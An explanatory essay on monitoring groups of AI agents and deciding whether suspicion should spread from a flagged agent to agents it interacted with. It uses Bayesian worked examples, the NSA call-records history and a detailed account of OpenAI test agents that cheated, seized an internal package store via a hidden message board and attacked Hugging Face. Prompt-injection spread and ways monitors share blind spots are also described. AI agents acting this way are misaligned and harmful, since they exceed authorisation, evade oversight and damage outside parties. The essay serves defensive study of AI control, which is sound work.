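# Should suspicion spread to agents that interacted with a flagged AI agent?

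## Flagged agents, their counterparties and what monitoring can do

Companies increasingly run AI agents in groups and use automatic monitors to watch them. When a monitor flags one agent, the operator has to decide what to do about that agent and the others it dealt with. Suppose a company's purchasing agent compares suppliers, drafts orders and posts notes on prices. One afternoon, a monitor reports that the agent tried to send suppliers' bank details to an outside address. Twenty other agents have read its messages that day. Most only noted a delivery date, but one has already approved a payment based on what it read. The operator can stop the purchasing agent at once. Deciding what to do about the other twenty is harder, because no monitor has flagged anything they did, yet each has read text from an agent that may have gone wrong hours earlier.

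Security agencies worry about cases much like this invented one. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. An intruder then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step.

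### Agents and how they come into contact

An AI agent is software built around a large language model, a program trained to produce text in response to text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent by a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for its user after each answer, an agent keeps working and changes its approach when a result is poor. The observing step matters most for the spread of suspicion, because whatever the agent reads there can shape its next plan.

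A counterparty is any agent that exchanged messages, files, memory or tasks with the flagged agent. Messages are the most obvious route for influence. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes researchers' attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, met in a public forum, in direct messages and in a marketplace. Delegation is a closer tie. One agent starts another, called a subagent, gives it part of a job and takes back the result, so each can influence the other. Shared files connect agents that never message each other. Persistent memory, the notes an agent keeps between sessions, lets a message affect a decision days later, when the sender may no longer be running.

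Some counterparties belong to somebody else. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, gives the everyday example of a business's agent placing a purchase order with a supplier's agent. The business can inspect and pause its own agent but not the supplier's, and it may never learn which other agents the supplier's agent deals with.

The contact graph records who passed something to whom, in what direction and when. Each step along it is a hop, so a counterparty's counterparty is two hops away. Direction and timing matter because a message that the purchasing agent sent at ten cannot carry an instruction that the agent first read at noon. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for tracing attacks through groups of agents, draws a link only where the recipient used the message in its next step. By that stricter standard, some of the twenty readers would drop out of the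 graph.

Even a complete list of one agent's direct contacts can mislead. In one of Microsoft Research's tests, an attacker asked an agent to act as another agent's "onboarding buddy" and report back. The go-between wrote its own friendly questionnaire rather than forwarding the request, and over five messages the target disclosed its user's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The target could see only a helpful peer. The attacker was two hops away and so would not appear on a list of the target's direct contacts.

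### What a monitor reads and how often it errs

A monitor is a program, often a language model, that examines what agents do. A flag is the monitor's report that an agent may be misbehaving, and it can be wrong. The monitor can read an agent's outputs (its messages and finished work), its tool calls (the commands it uses to take actions such as sending an email or making a payment), and its reasoning (the text many models write before they act, also called the chain of thought).

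Developers differ on how much of an agent's activity a monitor should see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into approving an action, and removes tool results because they can contain hostile text. OpenAI now scrutinises its agents' chains of thought much more closely, along with their tools and actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The approaches complement each other, since an agent that hides its intent may still issue a plainly harmful command, and reasoning may reveal harmful intent when every command looks harmless.

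Anthropic's choice makes it harder to assess a flagged agent's counterparties. If an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. This hardly matters for blocking the command, but an operator wondering about twenty other agents wants to know exactly where the flagged agent got its information.

Four quantities describe how far to trust a flag. The base rate is the share of all agents that are misbehaving before anyone considers a flag. Sensitivity is the share of misbehaving agents that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound agents that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are right. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*,

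precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Anthropic measured its monitor on single actions, not whole agents, but the figures still illustrate the formula. The monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, which puts its sensitivity at 83%, though the sample is very small. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. In ten thousand actions, the monitor would catch about eight of the ten dangerous ones and block about forty harmless ones, so roughly one flag in six would be correct. If one action in a hundred were dangerous, about two in three of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

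Operators can also shift the balance between misses and false alarms. Anthropic's monitor works in two stages. The fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overstepping actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The slower second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Watching a counterparty "more closely" often means moving it towards the first-stage-only setting, with fewer misses and more false alarms.

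Human reviewers can catch less than an automated monitor does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor slipped one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and the monitor blocked it 89% of the time. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after fifty or more prompts. A reviewer who knows that an agent is under suspicion would presumably look harder than these testers, who did not know what the study was measuring. But human review will probably add little if an operator sends twenty more agents' actions to the same tired person.

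### Three things a flag can mean

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, or make an honest mistake about what a command will affect. Text planted in a file or web page may hijack it (prompt injection), or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Blocking the action is the remedy in every case, so the monitor can do this without identifying the reason. But the operator needs to know the reason because it affects which other agents to suspect. For that purpose, overeagerness, mistakes and misalignment can be grouped together because they all come from the agent's own disposition. So when an agent is flagged, either someone's text hijacked it, it misbehaved of its own accord, or the flag is false.

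If the purchasing agent read a supplier's web page with hidden instructions in it, the problem came from outside and may have spread to other agents. The operator should check whichever agent supplied the link, any others that opened the page, and any that read the purchasing agent's messages after that moment. Microsoft Research sent one agent a message telling it to hand over private wallet data and forward the instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied, and the message kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. The researchers had written that message to spread, though, and an injection aimed only at one agent's access to bank details might go no further.

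If an agent misbehaves because of its own disposition, suspicion should fall on different agents. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, August 2026) describes an assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate treated this as a case of an agent reaching its user's goal by an unintended route. If the purchasing agent did something similar, the agents to worry about are those with the same model, similar instructions or the same kind of task, even if they never interacted with it. A counterparty built on another model and doing other work may be no more suspect than before. Contact and a common cause can also act together. In July 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*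 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents, many with impossible tasks, had joined an attack through a shared message board.

The flag may also be a false alarm. Perhaps the outside address belonged to the company's new accountants and the monitor had not been updated. The flag would then give no reason to be more suspicious of any of the twenty, and checking them because of it would waste the operator's resources. Attackers can also create false reports. On Microsoft Research's platform, an attacker induced one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting details. These were accusations by agents, not flags from a monitor, but a monitor that treats agents' complaints as evidence would be open to the same manipulation.

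An operator can't tell the three apart from the flag alone. Yan and colleagues' system labels each harmful step by where the harm entered: a message, a tool, the agent's memory, or the agent itself. Such labels require a stored record of everything in the agent's context at the time, and someone has to review it. Meanwhile, the twenty agents are still running, and the operator has to act before knowing which of the three the flag means.

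### How far to escalate, and for whom

Escalation is any increase in scrutiny or restriction. At the mild end, the operator keeps a counterparty's logs for longer and rereads them, or sets alerts for unusual behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend trust scores that fall when an agent behaves unusually, permissions that shrink automatically, and human approval before actions that are costly or hard to reverse. Microsoft Research adds limits on how many hops a message may travel, and quarantine when the operator suspects something is spreading. At the severe end, the operator pauses the agent or shuts it down. Anthropic's coding agent, as first described, stops and asks a human after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and shuts down if no human is available. Rereading an agent's logs doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but pausing an agent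 that pays invoices stops the payments.

There are three possible answers to who should receive this treatment. The first is to escalate for every agent in contact with the flagged one, on the ground that a missed case is worse than a wasted check. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a rationale for this. It distinguishes attacking agents from "infected" ones, which are sound agents that attackers have persuaded to give wrong answers. Under its "guilt-by-association principle", finding an infected agent makes it much more likely that an attacker is among its neighbours, and vice versa. In the experiments, the success rate of attacks through tools was 30% higher after three rounds when the defence dealt only with the attackers than when it dealt with both groups. But Zhou and colleagues planted the attackers themselves, and by their definition every infection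 traces back to an attacker, so association was bound to be informative. Their result supports the hijacking reading of a flag but is little help with the other two. Their system also classifies agents one by one instead of treating every contact as a suspect.

The opposite answer is to judge each agent only by its own conduct. On this view, reading a message is not an offence, and the monitor already covers all twenty agents, so it will flag any that does something dangerous. Anthropic's monitor largely follows this approach. Its designers want it to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said", although they meant this to apply to an agent's excuses, not its contacts. The approach protects sound agents from rumour, and the 299 comments suggest that this protection has some value. But it depends heavily on the monitor. A monitor that misses 17% of dangerous actions will miss some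 by counterparties, and an agent that has absorbed a bad instruction but not yet acted on it has no conduct to judge. Anthropic makes an exception for delegation. Inside a subagent, the instruction from the agent that started it looks like a request from the user, so a hijacked agent's orders would appear fully authorised. The company therefore checks the task when one agent hands it to another, and checks again when the result comes back.

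The remaining answer is to escalate by degree, according to the link and the evidence, as happens at that second check. If the monitor finds something wrong in the subagent's history, it attaches a warning to the work rather than discarding it or stopping the agent that receives it. Yan and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole network. Their system starts from the agents that look riskiest and explores outward through their contacts. In training, it receives a small penalty for each step it adds to the suspect group, which discourages it from including every agent. It then treats the group as a hypothesis to verify before correcting anything.

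Under this policy, one of the purchasing agent's twenty readers, the one that approved a payment, would lose the power to make payments until somebody had read the exchange. Those that read messages sent after the suspicious web page would have their logs reviewed, and the rest would carry on as before. Of the three policies, this one requires the most from the operator. The operator needs a contact graph detailed enough to show who read what and when, and some estimate of how the transmission probability (the chance that contact with a misbehaving agent makes a sound one misbehave) differs between reading a message and accepting a task.

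## How much one flag says about the agents around it

An operator can work out part of that estimate before reading any logs. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, of which 0.5% are misbehaving, and its monitor flags 80% of misbehaving agents and 1% of sound ones. Each agent has dealt with 20 others, picked at random, and contact with a misbehaving agent makes a sound one misbehave 10% of the time. These figures are invented, and the 10% is the least certain because a message written to spread will usually corrupt far more of its readers than a note about a delivery date.

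### From a flag to a counterparty

The monitor flags 40 of the 50 misbehaving agents and about 100 of the 9,950 well-behaved ones. So 40 of its roughly 140 flags are correct, a precision of 29%.

An agent that interacted with a flagged agent has about a 3.4% chance of misbehaving. Of this, 2.9% comes from the contact, because the flag has a 29% chance of being right and a fault has a 10% chance of passing between agents. The other 0.5% is the base rate at which agents go wrong on their own. For an agent two hops away, the fault must cross a second link, also with a 10% chance, so contact adds only 0.3 percentage points and the total is 0.8%.

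These are the risks before the counterparty's own monitoring result counts. In the purchasing agent's case, the monitor had been watching all twenty readers and had flagged none of them. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the value of that reassurance. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that an agent is misbehaving divided by the chance that it is sound:

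odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the agent is misbehaving / chance of the evidence if it is sound).

The monitor flags 80% of misbehaving agents and 1% of sound ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an agent is misbehaving by 80, and a pass divides them by about five.

| Link to the flagged agent | Risk before the agent's own monitoring result | Risk once the monitor has passed it | Risk if a second, independent monitor then flags it |
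|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counterparty | 3.4% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Two hops away | 0.8% | 0.16% | 11% |
| No known link | 0.5% | 0.1% | 7.5% |

A flagged agent's counterparty that passed the monitor is about seven times as likely to be misbehaving as a passed agent with no known link, but it is still almost certainly sound. An operator who reviewed all the counterparties of one flagged agent would expect to find 0.14 misbehaving agents, or one for every seven flags. Even if the transmission probability were 100%, so that every contact with a misbehaving agent corrupted the other party, a passed counterparty's risk would be only 7.6%, because the original flag is probably false and the counterparty has already passed the monitor once.

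The flagged agent is a better place to start. If a reviewer reads its logs and finds that the flag was wrong, the risk for each of the twenty counterparties falls back to 0.1%. If the reviewer confirms the flag, the risk for each rises to 2.3%. One careful review therefore updates all twenty estimates, and in most cases it removes any reason to look further.

The example covers a single moment and counts only what a counterparty may have picked up from the flagged agent, not from its 19 other contacts. With these figures, each misbehaving agent turns two others, so one round of contact would raise the number of misbehaving agents from 50 to 150. The base rate would then be 1.5%, and the same monitor's precision would be 55%. An operator will trust flags too little if they keep using last week's base rate during an outbreak, and too much if they assume an outbreak after every flag.

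### How fast the circle of suspects grows

If suspicion spreads one hop from a flagged agent, it reaches 20 agents. Each of those has 19 other counterparties, so a second hop adds as many as 380 more. By the third hop, suspicion covers roughly half the company's agents, even allowing for overlaps.

The operator also has about 140 flags to deal with. The monitor has flagged 1.395% of all agents, so the chance that none of an agent's 20 counterparties has a flag is (1 − 0.01395)²⁰, or about 0.755. About 24% of agents are therefore within one hop of a flag. Each agent has 400 others within two hops, and (1 − 0.01395)⁴⁰⁰ is less than 0.004, so over 99% of agents are within two hops of a flag. The average agent has about five flagged agents at exactly two hops. Watching every agent within two hops of a flag more closely would mean watching nearly all of the company's agents more closely, which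 an operator could do without a contact graph.

Accounting for the direction and timing of messages reduces the number of agents under suspicion. Suppose the records show that half of an agent's contacts could not have passed anything to it, because it only sent messages to them or because the exchange came too early. With ten relevant contacts per agent, about 13% of agents are downstream of a flag at one hop and about 79% at two. The reduction at one hop is useful, but two hops still include most of the company's agents.

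Real agents also differ in how many others they deal with. A scheduling agent might have 200 counterparties and a report-writing agent five. At the same flag rate, the scheduling agent would have at least one flagged counterparty 94% of the time, and the report-writing agent 7% of the time. Anyone who follows links outward from flagged agents will repeatedly reach the busiest agents, because an agent with 200 contacts is ten times as likely as an agent with 20 to be on any given contact list.

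Some of this suspicion is deserved. On average, one of the scheduling agent's 200 contacts is misbehaving, which gives the scheduling agent about a 10% chance of having gone wrong. But the operator knew that before any flag arrived. By chance alone, almost three of those contacts should be flagged. If only one is, the scheduling agent's risk falls to about 5% before counting its own monitoring result, because the 199 passes outweigh the single flag. A rule that escalates for any agent with a flagged contact would still treat that one flag as grounds for alarm, and would keep the scheduling agent under permanent restriction.

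### What contact is good for

Knowing that an agent had contact with a flagged one helps the operator most when interpreting further evidence. Suppose the company runs a second monitor on every agent that the first one passed, and the second is just as good and makes its errors independently. About 2,400 of these agents have a flagged counterparty. Among them, the second monitor would flag about 13 misbehaving agents and raise about 24 false alarms, so 36% of its flags would be right. Among the other 7,400 or so, it would flag about six misbehaving agents and raise about 74 false alarms, so only 7.5% of its flags would be right.

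The same alert therefore deserves a faster response when it concerns a counterparty of a flagged agent. If the company can run the second monitor on only a quarter of its agents, it should choose those with a flagged counterparty. Contact alone is weak grounds for suspecting any of them, but it is a good way to decide where to use limited extra checking.

All this depends on the second monitor making its own mistakes. Two monitors built on similar language models may overlook the same things.

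### When two monitors make the same mistake

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models err together when they judge the same claims. It applies equally to two monitors judging the same agent. If they err at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors (zero when the errors are independent), then

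chance that both err = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a realistic value for *ρ*. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The task was quite different from monitoring agents, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed with each other, so the correlation between two real monitors' errors could be higher or lower.

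In the worked example, a correlation of 0.39 raises the chance that both monitors flag the same sound agent from 0.01% to 0.40%. Across the company, the number of sound agents with two flags rises from one to about 39. When both monitors flag an agent picked at random, they are right 97% of the time if they are independent, but only 47% of the time with the correlation. An operator who took the second flag as near-proof would be wrong about half the time, and would then trace the contacts of a sound agent.

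Shared errors also make the second monitor less likely to catch misbehaving counterparties that the first monitor has passed. It would catch only 49% of them, instead of 80%. Its flags on counterparties the first monitor passed would still be right 36% of the time, because the correlation cuts its new false alarms in the same proportion. But that holds only if the monitors share misses and false alarms to the same degree. If an attacker has found wording that both monitors overlook, they may share misses but few false alarms, and precision would fall to about 25%. If their errors were identical, the second monitor would never flag an agent that the first had passed, so running it would waste money.

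Buying the second monitor from another company helps only modestly. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false statements. In one comparison, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Those models erred often, so some of their shared errors would have occurred by chance. When false alarms are as rare as 1%, nearly all joint false alarms come from correlation, so lowering it matters more. Even then, the same reduction in the worked example would raise the precision of a double flag only from 49% to 56%.

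More accurate models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

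The two monitors could also read different things, such as tool calls and reasoning. Gorbett and colleagues tested a related approach, reading models' internal activity instead of their answers. The judgements were more accurate, but the errors were no less correlated (0.28 against 0.25). But both methods worked from the same statements, so two monitors that see different parts of an agent's record might still share fewer mistakes.

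An operator can measure some of the overlap in monitors' errors without knowing which agents are misbehaving. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. An operator could ask each monitor whether an agent kept to its instructions and, separately, whether it broke them. This method gives only a minimum, because it misses cases where both monitors confidently clear a misbehaving agent on both questions.

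False flags can also cluster among agents that interact. If a monitor has an out-of-date address for the company's accountants, it may flag the purchasing agent and then three counterparties for writing to the correct one. The four flags look like spreading misbehaviour, but they all result from the same error, so the contact between the agents adds nothing to the evidence.

### How suspicion feeds itself

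Suppose that none of the 10,000 agents is misbehaving. The monitor still flags about 100 of them. The operator responds by watching each flagged agent's 20 counterparties on a looser threshold, which misses fewer bad agents but wrongly flags 6% of sound ones. Each flag then produces an average of 20 × 6% = 1.2 new ones. If the operator treats the new flags the same way, those 1.2 lead to 1.44 more, then 1.73, and suspicion spreads through the company even though no agent is misbehaving.

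At the ordinary threshold of 1%, each flag produces only 0.2 new ones on average, and the chain dies out after adding about one false flag for every four original ones. The tipping point is one new flag per flag, which an agent with 20 contacts reaches at a false-positive rate of 5%. The scheduling agent, with its 200 contacts, reaches it at 0.5%, so even the ordinary threshold is past the tipping point.

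The looser setting is plausible. On its own, the first stage of Anthropic's monitor blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and an agent that takes hundreds of actions has many chances to trigger it.

How far the chain runs depends on whether the monitor gives the same result every time it checks the same agent. If it does, it can wrongly flag at most 6% of the company, about 600 agents. If each check has an independent chance of error, that limit doesn't apply. A sound agent checked once for each of its 20 counterparties would then have a 71% chance of at least one false flag.

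The number of new flags is a poor guide to whether misbehavior is spreading. In the original example, where each misbehaving agent leads two others to misbehave, checking a flagged agent's counterparties at the ordinary threshold produces about 0.7 new flags. In the company with no misbehaving agents, checking at the looser threshold produces 1.2, so an operator who watched only the count would worry more about that company.

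It helps to work out how many false flags to expect before checking the counterparties. Among 20 sound counterparties at a 6% false-positive rate, one or two flags are no evidence of spread. Five or more would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times, unless the agents share some feature that triggers false flags. The operator can also keep suspicion from spreading further by using the looser threshold to choose which logs to read, but not to extend the investigation to more counterparties. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm would each do.

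### Telephone contact chaining

Intelligence analysts faced the same arithmetic with telephone numbers. After the September 2001 attacks, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' call records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how analysts started each search from a "seed", a number that a designated official had reasonable grounds to link with terrorism, and could follow its contacts out to three hops.

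The Board, an independent agency within the US government, illustrated the growth by assuming that each number had 75 contacts. A single search would reach 5,625 numbers at the second hop and over 420,000 at the third. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012, which on the same assumption would bring in more than 120 million numbers. These figures ignore overlaps between contact lists, so the true totals would be lower for a real network with 75 contacts per number. But the Board expected that most or all people even at the first hop would have no connection with terrorism. In the programme's first three years under court supervision, the NSA passed about 2,900 numbers to the FBI and other agencies, in 277 reports.

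The Board then examined twelve cases that the intelligence agencies had presented as successes, and found none in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. In seven cases the records added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots, but the FBI had nearly always obtained the same information by other means. In one case they arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, whom a court later convicted of sending money to the armed group Al Shabaab. The NSA had found an indirect link between his San Diego number and a number in Somalia, but the FBI had investigated Moalin years earlier, and his number had already come up in other inquiries.

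In five of the twelve cases, the records indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts, so investigators could turn elsewhere. The Board called this "negative reporting", and the majority gave it little weight against the privacy of a whole country. It may be more useful to an operator of agents, who can use a contact graph to show that 19 of the 20 agents that read the purchasing agent's messages did so before it went wrong.

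The majority recommended ending the programme. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed. Brand argued that the value of having the records ready might become clear only when another large plot emerged. Cook argued that the Board had undervalued their use in setting priorities and checking other intelligence. Yet all five supported an immediate cut from three hops to two. The Board reasoned that each extra hop makes the connection more remote and "adds exponentially greater numbers of 'false positives'". Analysts would need fresh grounds for suspecting a number at the second hop before they could search outward from it. The same rule would stop suspicion among agents from reinforcing itself, provided the fresh grounds were stronger than a flag at the looser threshold.

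The Board was judging whether bulk collection added anything to the FBI's other methods, so its findings are only weak evidence about how well contact predicts involvement. It also saw a use for the second hop. If a suspect often calls three numbers, and two of those always call each other around the same time, investigators have reason to look at those two before the third, even though all three are one hop from the suspect. Operators of agents can go further than the NSA could with these records, because they can often read what the agents sent each other and drop the harmless links.

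Limiting searches to two hops did not keep them small. In a later report, on the programme that replaced bulk collection, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that 14 court orders in one year had brought in 434 million records on more than 19 million numbers. It attributed this to the "exponential math of two-hop collection". If each number had 75 contacts, 14 seeds would have reached fewer than 80,000 numbers. Busy numbers probably explain much of the difference, since a single switchboard at the first hop brings in everyone who has called it.

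## What contact predicted when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

For most of the telephone numbers the NSA collected, a link to a suspect meant very little. Contact was a far better guide in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, investigated separately. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions.

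The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use one particular software weakness to extract a secret code. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it intended each agent to work alone. But the agents shared access to an internal store of software packages, and some began leaving messages for one another there. The messages grew into a board where agents traded ways to cheat on the test.

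### Who joined the attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting on July 7. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 of them had used the main board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI has not published the exact number launched, but "tens of thousands" suggests between 20,000 and 100,000, so between 0.7% and 3.5% of all agents took part. Among agents that had used the board, 58% took part, which is 17 to 83 times the overall rate.

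The share that joined was even higher, over 90%, among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

| Group | Agents | Joined the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | 20,000 to 100,000 | about 700 | 0.7% to 3.5% |
| Used the board at any time | about 1,200 | about 700 | 58% |
| On the board at least four hours before the attack | 533 | more than 480 | over 90% |
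| All other board users | about 670 | about 170 to 220 | 25% to 33% |

The fourth row is the second row minus the third. Many of the agents in the fourth row had probably stopped running before the attack, or reached the board as the attack was ending.

OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so the investigators had almost no record of agents that never used it. If some of those agents also attacked Hugging Face, the true share of attackers in the whole population is higher, and contact was less informative than the comparison suggests. The investigators also defined taking part broadly enough to include an agent that only searched the web for Hugging Face passwords, and some of the 533 may have joined only briefly.

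Contact predicted participation better at some times than at others. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, when about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack, the same agent got private data out of a Hugging Face server. Another agent did the same and posted the result, and by the afternoon participation had risen to over 90%. Most of these agents had already been in contact for hours, but now they had a working attack to pass on. An operator who had estimated the transmission probability from the agents' behaviour on July 10 would have set it far too low for July 11.

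Using the board was also misconduct in itself. OpenAI had not authorised it, and most of the messages that shared information were about cheating. An operator who judged each agent only by its own behaviour would have had grounds to stop all 1,200. But the purchasing agent's twenty readers were using an approved channel to do their jobs, so their operator shouldn't expect close to 90% of them to go wrong.

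### Three alerts

OpenAI had several chances to look at the whole group. On May 12, an agent in a training run posted the first message on an earlier board, asking other agents for a missing file. Later that month, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission.

On June 27, a security monitor reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and linked it to the use of the package store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

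The next alert came on July 5, after heavy traffic from agents had disabled the store. This time, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a fresh copy, which incidentally erased the messages. But OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. They repaired the software and let testing resume on July 7. Agents were posting messages again the next day.

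The third alert, on July 19, was about unusual requests from accounts connected with the store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. The next day, they linked their agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended on July 13. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on July 16.

### What checking everyone on the board could have caught

Nobody at OpenAI checked every agent on the board after the early alerts, so we can only infer what a check would have found. A check on June 27 would probably have found agents teaching each other ways around the network restrictions, activity that OpenAI now dates to the previous day. It might also have led to two administrator accounts that agents had created that evening. Responders would then have had a week to act before the outage.

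But a list of the June agents would not have included the July attackers, who started later and used a fresh copy of the store with none of the old messages. The two groups shared a model and a test. Agents running the internal model that later led the attack had helped take over the store in June, and OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the first board was active. An operator who tracked only contact would have missed this connection, but also tracking shared models and tasks would have given them a reason to watch the test closely when it restarted.

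By July 11, contact would have been enough to identify most of the agents that joined the attack. Suppose a monitor had flagged one agent on the board shortly before the attack began, and OpenAI had paused all 533 agents that had been on the board for four hours or more. Over 90% of those agents were about to join the attack, and they made up 69% to 76% of all the agents that eventually joined. The pause would have affected at most 2.7% of the agents launched.

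The group of suspects also would not have kept growing as it did in the invented company of 10,000 agents, where every hop added hundreds more. On a shared board, every reader is one hop from every writer, so the first hop takes in the whole group and further hops add little. If OpenAI had wrongly paused an agent, it would have lost a test result, which is a much smaller loss than when a company stops paying its suppliers.

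The investigation gives some support for searching for agents by the channel they used. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which it had found by looking for signs of the steps in the intrusion. OpenAI estimated that these covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for every agent that had touched the board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. With these added, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the agent or script that had probably sent them. The comparison favors the second search, because the messages all came from the board and OpenAI had not compiled the first set as a complete record. Still, the first search had missed most of the agents writing about the attack.

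### Contact without a meeting

On July 19, agents in a separate test run regained administrator control of OpenAI's package store. They ran on a different internal model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. The earlier agents had left keys and working code in a part of the store that anyone could read. The new agents found and used this material, so they didn't need to exchange messages with the earlier ones.

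A contact graph of messages between running agents would show no link between these two groups. To show the link, the graph has to include stored files and record which agent wrote each one and which agents opened it later. Cleaning up after an incident also becomes more urgent, because any file that responders leave behind can be read by agents started after the agent that wrote it has stopped.

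The July agents often passed on their work in this way. The agent that founded the main board wrote up its findings for a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during the periods when the newcomer was active. Before submitting their answers, other agents set up scripts to post information to the board after the agents had stopped. Wijk and colleagues also noticed that a later wave of agents rediscovered the board after July 13 and copied the first wave's method of signing messages.

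Some contacts don't appear on the main board. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists an earlier board, two more in the same package store and at least two meeting places on the open internet. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the store, so little is missing from its records in this case. But an operator who finds one hidden channel can't assume it is the only one.

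### The case for a common cause

Contact can predict misbehaviour without causing it. The agents on the board were also taking the same test, most ran on the same model, and many had a task that nobody could complete as intended.

The clearest evidence is which tasks agents discussed on the board. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI assigned the tasks before the agents had any contact with each other, so the board cannot have caused this pattern. Agents looked for other ways to succeed because they were stuck, and that search led them to the board. The longer OpenAI let agents reason, the more often they ended up there, though the extra time would also have given them more chances to find it by accident.

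The evidence about models is harder to interpret. About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. OpenAI has not published how many of all the agents it launched ran on each model, so the 95% figure alone doesn't show that agents on the internal model were more likely to attack. The agents that reached the board allow a rough comparison, because the search that found them identified 1,074 on the internal model and 122 on Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, then about 29% of the Sol agents joined the attack, compared with about 62% of the agents on the internal model. Both groups had access to the same messages, so the gap suggests that the model mattered, but the groups may also have differed in when they arrived and how long they could run.

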